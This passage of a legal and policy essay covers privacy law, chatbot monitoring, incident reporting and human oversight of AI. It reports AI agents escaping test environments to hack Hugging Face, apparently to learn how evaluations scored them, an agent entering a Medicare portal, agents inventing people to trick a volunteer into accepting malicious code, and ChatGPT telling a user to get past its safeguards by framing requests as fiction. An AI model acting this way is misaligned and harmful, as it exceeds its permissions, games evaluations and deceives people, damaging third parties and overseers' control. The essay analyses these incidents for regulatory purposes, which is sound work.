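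In May 2026, four Canadian privacy authorities concluded that the initial development of ChatGPT had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, but noted that OpenAI had begun to make changes, according to OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). The EDPB's consultation closed on 30 October, so its text may still change.

### Training on private messages

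On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had given up plans to train models on private messages. Forum posts are public, but people write private messages to a particular person, and purpose limitation explains well why that makes a difference. A patient who emails a friend about a diagnosis expects the friend to read the email, and perhaps the friend's assistant to file it, but does not expect a company to build a product with it.

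The authority reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but this right hardly helps the patient, who may not know that the friend uses an assistant. A promise by the company not to train on any private messages protects both of them. Promises about health data and other special categories are less complete, because only some companies have made them and the authority is still negotiating. The authority's statement is not a formal decision, so no court has tested its view that such training breaks the GDPR.

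The promises may hinder safety work only slightly. Real mailboxes would be good material for teaching an assistant to recognise hidden instructions, but developers can invent mailboxes and attacks instead, and the necessity test requires them to try such alternatives first. When the danger comes from the user, invented data can help to train a detector, but the company still has to run the detector on real conversations.

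### Should companies monitor everyone's conversations?

At a conference in March, Mengyi Xu, a lawyer at Anthropic, counted the tension between safety and privacy among the "hardest questions" the company faces every day, as Whitford (2026), in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, reported. The argument for monitoring is roughly this:

1. Severe misuse, such as planning a massacre, is rare, but a single case can cost many lives.
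2. A company can find it only by scanning the content of conversations and keeping records.
3. Milder means do not prevent enough of it.
4. The company may therefore scan all conversations and keep records of them.

The first premise is true of massacres but not of everything that a company might want to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A company that starts by scanning for mass violence and then adds other serious harms is soon scanning for something common. Where misuse is rare, scanning looks necessary, but it is also harder to justify because almost everyone scanned is innocent.

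The second premise combines two claims, that companies must scan messages and that they must keep records of them. Scanning is often unavoidable. A company can spot a hundred accounts that share a payment card without reading any messages, but it can detect one person's plan only from what that person writes. Keeping records is not always necessary, because a filter can block a dangerous answer immediately and store nothing. Records help when the danger emerges only over several conversations, or when a user wants to contest a ban. For both purposes, the company could usually keep the conversations that its scans flagged and delete the rest, though it would then lose any dangerous series of messages that each looked harmless.

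The third premise holds better for some dangers than for others. To prevent biological attacks, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data and check the identity of customers who want help with laboratory work. These methods do little to prevent shootings, which require no rare knowledge. Training the model to refuse is also unreliable. Months before one shooting, according to reports in the magazine *Mother Jones*, ChatGPT advised the future attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction.

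The argument still supports a weaker conclusion than its fourth line. A company has a good case for letting software scan conversations for a few very severe harms and for storing the conversations the software flags, but a much weaker case for keeping everything because it might be useful later.

Under the GDPR, such scanning would probably rest on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts this basis for online platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content, and respondents to its consultation supported the clarification (EDPB, 2026). But chatbot conversations are more private than platform posts, and they often contain special category data because people tell chatbots about illnesses, sex and faith. The company therefore also needs an exception under Article 9, and the EU has not written one for this kind of scanning.

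### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that users have 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, and one in a million is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it produces

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms and

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

The detector classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly, but only about one in 1,011 of its alarms is real. Raising its detection rate to 100% would catch one more dangerous conversation a day. Reducing its false alarm rate to 0.01% of harmless conversations would prevent 90,000 false alarms a day.

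An alarm is therefore no reason to call the police or even to close an account. If errors were random, someone who talks to the chatbot three times a day would have about a two-thirds chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. But errors cluster around certain people, such as crime writers, hunters and anyone troubled by violent thoughts.

The usual answer is to have a person check each alarm. At five minutes per conversation, 100,099 alarms take about 8,300 hours, a day's work for roughly 1,200 reviewers reading seven hours each. A reviewer would see a real case about once every twelve working days and could easily come to expect every alarm to be false. The false alarms would mostly be strangers' private conversations, so human review is itself a substantial intrusion.

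Now suppose that the reviewers recognise 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly report 1% of the harmless ones. The police would receive 94 correct reports and 1,000 wrong ones every day. That is about 365,000 wrong reports a year, any of which might lead police to visit an innocent person. For half of the reports to be correct, reviewers would have to wrongly report fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless conversations they see.

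Records of earlier alarms could improve these odds. If one account in a million belongs to someone planning an attack, a first alarm raises the probability for that account to about one in 1,000. A second alarm, if it is independent of the first, raises it to about 50%. This is a reason to keep flagged conversations for a while. But alarms on the same account are often not independent. A crime writer, for example, will set off the detector with every chapter.

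### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, said that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it. They found a breach of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for telling the police.

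Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system had flagged her conversations several times, and that employees debated whether to contact the police before the company's leadership decided against it. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic. After the ban, she opened another account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

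The detector worked on the first account and people read the conversations, so more scanning would not have helped. OpenAI could have set a lower threshold for reporting and been better at recognising a banned user. Recognising banned users requires personal data that identifies people the company has already banned for violence, but it does not require monitoring everyone more closely.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and no longer requires a user to mention a target, means and time before it reports a possible attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police. This is reassuring about one account, but it doesn't show how many harmless users the new criteria would also catch. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for violent content in the same period and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. *Ottawa demands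 OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, asked the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. At the rates in the example above, that would be more than 36 million conversations.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, does not oppose disclosure to prevent violence. Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) quotes him saying that Canada must protect people from imminent harm in a way that respects privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds". He did not say what those thresholds should be. A bill the government introduced the same week would make it easier for the police to request data from foreign companies, but would not require those companies to report anything unprompted. The title of law professor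 Michael Geist's article, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, indicates that he prefers to make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases.

EU law may already impose a duty to report. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower threshold than credible and imminent planning. The article does not require hosting services to look for such information, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as one.

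British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June into how ChatGPT used personal data in its answers to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and whether that use was appropriate, given that answers can influence behaviour. In September his office ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has gone to court to challenge the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). A data protection authority is investigating what an AI safety researcher would call a failure of the model's safeguards.

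OpenAI also cited privacy in court when it argued that the shooter's chat logs should stay sealed. Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing the company in California. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs' release, except for passages on making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called OpenAI's reference to the province's privacy law vague and noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The province wanted the logs public. The GDPR would not have protected the shooter's data either, because it covers only living people, although it could protect others mentioned in the logs.

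### Looking for patterns instead of people

Companies can learn a good deal about misuse without letting staff read individual conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see descriptions such as "requests for help with job applications", along with each group's share of all conversations.

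Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this kind of analysis in *Who's in Charge?* to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand personal decisions over to the model. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 was a severe case, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate these exchanges favourably, so complaints would have been a poor way to find them.

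The method suits harms that affect many people in similar ways. Anthropic has also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious. It has also shown Anthropic what its detectors wrongly flag, such as talk about fighting monsters in a fantasy game. The method is useless for finding a lone attacker. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample of 1.5 million contains one or two, and Clio is designed to discard groups that small. Aggregate analysis can therefore improve detectors but not replace them. It still counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, because software reads every conversation in the sample.

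Deleting data sooner reduces the harm from leaks and from later misuse of the records. How much it hinders safety work depends on what the company deletes. If OpenAI had deleted all conversations after 30 days, those from June 2025 would have been gone before August, and neither the police nor the courts could have examined them after the shooting. If it had kept only flagged conversations, it would still have had those from the first account, but perhaps little from the second. Anthropic's 2025 terms similarly allow it to keep conversations that break its rules for up to two years, while chats that users delete normally disappear within 30 days.

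A company can't always keep such a promise. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until September. A company can rule out court demands for its records only by not recording the data in the first place.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

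Monitoring conversations reduces some people's privacy to protect others, whereas testing for discrimination can require sensitive data about the same people it is meant to protect. Take the firm whose assistant ranks 4,000 job applicants and shortlists 200. If 400 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and only 8 of them are shortlisted, their rate is 2%, compared with 5.3% for everyone else. The firm can't detect this gap without knowing which applicants belong to the minority, and Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits it from processing that information.

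Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They also had to restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

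In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this with a new Article 4a, which would have extended the exception to all AI systems and models, and to deployers as well as providers. It would also have lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". This matters in practice because a firm that finds synthetic data inconvenient might claim that real data is necessary, but could hardly claim that it is strictly necessary.

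The data protection authorities did not reject the idea. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) acknowledges that undetected bias may be a greater danger to people than the processing needed to find it, and that the list of high-risk systems can never be complete. But it calls for keeping the strict necessity standard for everyone. For systems outside the high-risk category, it recommends limiting the exception to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and asks the legislators to give examples. It also insists that DPAs should supervise the processing.

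Council and Parliament accepted the main criticism and restored strict necessity in their May 2026 agreement, while the new Article 4a kept the wider scope. This is a sensible result because a deployer is often best placed to see whom a system disadvantages, and the stricter wording still obliges it to try less intrusive methods first.

The firm would first invent pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and check whether the assistant ranks them differently. This takes no data about real applicants, but it misses bias that works through other details, such as the schools that members of the minority tend to have attended. To find that bias, the firm needs real data, and a small sample may not be enough. A tenth of the applicants would include about 40 members of the minority. The firm would expect two of them to make the shortlist if the assistant treated everyone alike,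 and fewer than one at the actual rate, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. If the firm collects too little sensitive data, it intrudes on 40 people's privacy without finding out whether its assistant discriminates.

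## Data breaches and AI incidents

Data protection law and the AI Act require organisations to report different kinds of failure to different authorities. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked other organisations' systems during tests, and neither set of rules fitted these cases well.

### Two kinds of failure

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see data they had no right to see. It can be an accident, such as an employee emailing the payroll to the wrong address, and it need not have harmed anyone.

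The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply;
- a breach of the obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

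The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. In September 2025, it published a draft that clarifies what makes an incident serious and includes a reporting template, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

If the email assistant that ranks job applications forwards 4,000 of them to a stranger, the firm has a personal data breach. If it ranks every applicant over fifty last, no data has leaked, but this may be a serious incident because EU law prohibits age discrimination in recruitment. If it can't find an invoice and tries but fails to break into the supplier's computer to get it, this is probably neither a breach nor a serious incident, although an AI safety researcher would find it more alarming than the forwarded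 applications.

### Who reports, and how quickly

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the DPA of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well. The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report.

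For high-risk AI systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). Shorter limits apply to deaths and to disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a deployer that discovers an incident must contact the provider and, if it gets no answer within 24 hours, report the incident itself. Article 73 applies from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so there will be little to report under it before December 2027.

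Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists them, including a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks and model theft.

| | Personal data breach (GDPR) | Serious incident, high-risk system (AI Act) | Serious incident, general-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
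|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Controller | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Provider |
| To whom | DPA | Market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline after becoming aware | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
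| Later reports | In stages, as information becomes available | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Every 4 weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Telling the people affected | Required if the risk to them is high | Not required | Not required |

The AI Act's longer deadlines make sense because a company can often see at once that a database has leaked, but may need days to find out whether a model caused an accident. That difficulty does not explain why nobody has to tell the people affected. Just as people can change their passwords after a leak, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system could ask for a new decision, but only if they know about the fault. Under Article 73, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, so several offices may know about the fault even though the applicant does not.

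### The Medicare case

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

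| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
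| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow, but OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days.

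Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also announced that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. He testified that his staff had treated the matter as a technical one and written to their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He added that the company now reports such incidents immediately.

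Data breach laws probably did not apply. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, other personal information or credentials. Australian organisations must report a breach if it is likely to cause serious harm to the people affected, according to *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. The GDPR has a lower threshold, but it also covers only breaches of personal data. If OpenAI is right about what the agent saw, neither law would have required a report.

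OpenAI's account is plausible, because the portal exists to publish statistics. But its finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the records it searched. Data without names can also still identify people. In 2016 the Australian health department published supposedly anonymous Medicare billing records, and researchers at the University of Melbourne later identified some of the patients.

If the agent had instead read patient records, and Australia had the GDPR's 72-hour rule, Services Australia would have had to notify because it controlled the records. It could reasonably have said that it became aware of the breach on 15 September, when it confirmed the vulnerability, which would have given it until 18 September to notify. OpenAI's 83 days would not have counted toward the deadline. Legislators wrote breach notification rules with criminals in mind, and criminals don't report themselves,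 so the rules place the duty on the organisation attacked.

If a 72-hour limit had also applied to the company running the agent, and had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The limit still would not have covered the 54 days during which nobody at the company had noticed the intrusion.

### Three cases with different reporting duties

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that both companies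 informed the Commission before the public.

Since both have signed the Code of Practice, its five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks seems to apply, provided the AI Act covers tests at all. If the agents also reached the personal data of Hugging Face's users, the platform would have had its own duty to notify a DPA.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In late July, agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

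Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind. The institute had also turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and errors in the task description sometimes led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. Cai points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* that these agents, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face, did not have to escape to reach the internet, because the institute had given them access.

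The institute detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the tests within an hour. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It contacted the affected parties and published its findings on 4 August. The AI Act did not require any of this, because the institute is outside the EU and the attempts had failed.

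In the Spanish case, the agent appears to have done what its user wanted. In September, AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* announced the first breach reported to the authority in which the attacker used an AI agent. The agent altered personal data and gained access to invoices. These details come from the breached organisation, and the AEPD has yet to examine them. It warns that one case does not show a trend. AEPD's *Informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) reports 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so some of these breaches may also have involved it.

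The GDPR worked as intended here, because the victim reported the breach to the AEPD. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AEPD wants organisations to include AI attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether their procedures are fast enough. But the AEPD did not name the model, so the provider may never find out that its model was involved. Unless it does, it cannot report the incident under the Code of Practice.

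### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without meeting the requirements for a finished product.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, according to MLex (2026), and OpenAI was testing them, so on a plain reading the exemption applies. The exception for real-world testing is of limited help, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

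Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, worries that an AI system might escape its test environment and enter the market on its own. He told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such cases. Placing a product on the market normally means supplying it commercially, and no one supplies an escaped system, so the escape alone does not end the exemption.

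The Commission's own argument is better. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Recital 97 gives this some support, since it says the obligations for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the obligations can apply to other internal uses. Lagodinsky replied that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. The Medicare agent shows the difficulty of deciding case by case. OpenAI found the incident among its evaluation and training runs, although research into medical spending sounds like ordinary office work.

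Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. This is a persuasive policy argument, but a company facing a fine will rely on the wording of the exemption, which depends on whether the model is on the market and does not mention the damage a test causes. The exemption does not help a company whose model was already on sale. For unreleased models, legislators would do better to amend the text than to wait for a court to stretch its meaning.

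As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. By September, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

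A spokesperson has since said that the Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Even if the Commission can overcome the exemption, the dates may be a problem, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, after the attacks on Hugging Face and the three other organisations.

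### How far could the GDPR fill the gap?

The GDPR has no matching exemption. It makes some allowances for scientific research, but a company that processes personal data in a laboratory still needs a legal basis and adequate security. Since the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, a DPA could act even where the exemption protects a company from the AI Office. It could also impose a higher fine, up to 4% of worldwide turnover compared with 3% under the AI Act.

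But a DPA can act only if the agent processed personal data. The British tests would meet this condition, because an agent researched the maintainers of a software project and then tried to deceive them. Information about named volunteers is personal data even if it is public, and it is hard to imagine a legal basis for collecting it to trick them. An agent that copies only program code from a server would be outside the GDPR, however much damage it did. Authorities would also have to settle who is responsible for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

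The GDPR's territorial scope is a further limit. Suppose that an agent in a Californian laboratory copies the customer list of a German online shop. (Such a case is plausible, since MLex mentions an incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.) The shop must notify its DPA, but the GDPR binds the company that ran the agent only if Article 3 covers the copying. It does if the copying took place in the context of the activities of one of the company's EU offices. If the company has no EU office, the copying must be related to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

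Large AI companies have European subsidiaries and customers, but an experiment in California is not obviously connected with either. The Court of Justice has interpreted this kind of connection broadly. In 2014 it held that EU data protection law applied to the search engine run by Google's American parent company, because a Spanish subsidiary sold advertising for it. A DPA could similarly argue that an AI company tests its models in order to sell them in Europe. This argument is plausible, but a company would certainly contest it.

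If the argument succeeded, the company might also have to tell the people whose data its agent had taken. Article 14 requires a controller that obtains personal data from a source other than the people it concerns to inform them within a month, with some exceptions. Under such a rule, if the Medicare agent had collected patient records, OpenAI would have had to inform the patients by 19 July, more than three weeks before the first known internal record of the incident.

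The GDPR would not have protected Australian patients from an American company's agent, but Australia's Privacy Act applies to foreign companies that do business in the country and prohibits collecting personal information by unlawful or unfair means. Many AI companies call for more regulation, but White quotes Australian Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind's concern that they "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". Kind sees a disregard for existing frameworks, and considers those on cybersecurity directly relevant to the leading developers' work.

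Kind was speaking about the industry in general and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the Privacy Act. Her criticism is fair where agents collect information about people, because a company can't avoid privacy law by calling the collection a test. But it does not cover everything that went wrong in the Medicare case. If the agent saw no personal information, the Privacy Act barely applied to the intrusion or to OpenAI's delay in reporting it.

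### Reporting to victims and reporting near misses

AI regulators could adopt breach notification's short deadline and its duty to tell those affected almost unchanged. A company that discovers its agent has entered or attacked someone else's system would have to inform the system's owner within 72 hours. The rule would apply even if the agent saw no personal data, caused no harm or ran on an unreleased model. The public could learn of the incident after the owner had fixed the vulnerability, since an earlier announcement might help other attackers.

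If a deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, it may never start for a company that doesn't check its agents' records. OpenAI looked for incidents and then had to answer for what it found. The rule would therefore also need to require companies to monitor agents during tests. The British institute drew the same lesson and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it is running.

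Companies also need to keep records of their agents' activity long enough to find incidents they missed, since OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by searching old records. Keeping these records is easier to justify than keeping users' private conversations, as long as the tests contain little real personal data.

AI safety researchers also want to know about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The European Commission says Article 73 aims partly to detect risks early, but an authority that hears only about harm that has already happened will often detect them late. The Code of Practice mentions data on near misses, but only as part of the information about a serious incident. A volunteer's refusal to accept malicious code would not by itself lead to a report.

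EU aviation rules are stricter. They require pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report certain dangerous occurrences within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and they limit when those reports can be used to punish people for honest mistakes. Similar protection would make sense for AI developers' staff, who may otherwise avoid looking for problems. It should not extend to a company that conceals an attack from the victim.

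An authority that receives too many incident reports cannot make good use of them. DPAs have had this problem with breach notifications, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed that controllers should notify them only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours. Suppose a developer runs a billion agent tests a year and an agent disobeys an instruction in one of every 10,000. If the developer had to report every case, the authority would receive 100,000 reports a year from this developer alone. If one test in 10 million affects an outside system, a duty limited to those cases would produce 100 reports a year. The developer could summarise the other cases by type and frequency, as long as it separately reported any attempt by an agent to deceive its staff or disable its monitoring.

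## Human oversight and explanation

Legislators and engineers both hope that a person will notice when an AI system makes a mistake, but they don't always have the same person in mind. It might be an official who reconsiders a rejected application, an operator who can switch the system off, or an engineer supervising an agent that produces output faster than anyone can read it.

### Three meanings of human oversight

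Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

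The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have decided anything.

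The ruling matters to the personnel manager whose assistant ranks 4,000 applications. The manager reads only the top 200 before choosing whom to interview. The ranking alone rules out the other 3,800 applicants, so a court could well treat it as an automated decision. Courts also look at what reviewers actually do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that staff involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. The Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

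Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and stop the systems. The design must also enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the overseers work for the deployer, and Article 14 gives a rejected applicant no right to speak to them.

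For AI safety researchers, oversight means keeping control of the system itself. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Supervisors may become unable to keep up with the system. Wen and colleagues demonstrated a mild form of this problem in 2024. They trained a model to give answers that people would approve of, then gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to check each one. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but evaluators accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

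### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

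Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants selected candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time.

Experienced professionals are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still often are. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

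People may not trust machines more than they trust each other. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The problem may be any advice that arrives before the reviewer has formed an opinion. If so, a firm could have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs which make people think before accepting a suggestion reduce overreliance, although participants liked those designs least.

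A reviewer is most useful when they have information that the system lacks. For example, a personnel manager may know that a local factory's former staff have gaps in their careers because it closed two years ago. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone had outperformed the AI.

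The right to contest a decision may protect people better than routine review because an applicant who objects can supply facts the assistant never had. The experiments tested reviewers who saw only the file and the machine's advice, so they provide little evidence about appeals. However, appeals help only people who know they have something to appeal against.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do most of what these policies expect of them. Green warns that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and then take the blame for it. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) also lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat.

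### Two thousand actions a day

Routine review also takes time. Suppose an assistant carries out 2,000 actions a day, such as opening messages, searching files and sending replies, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours.

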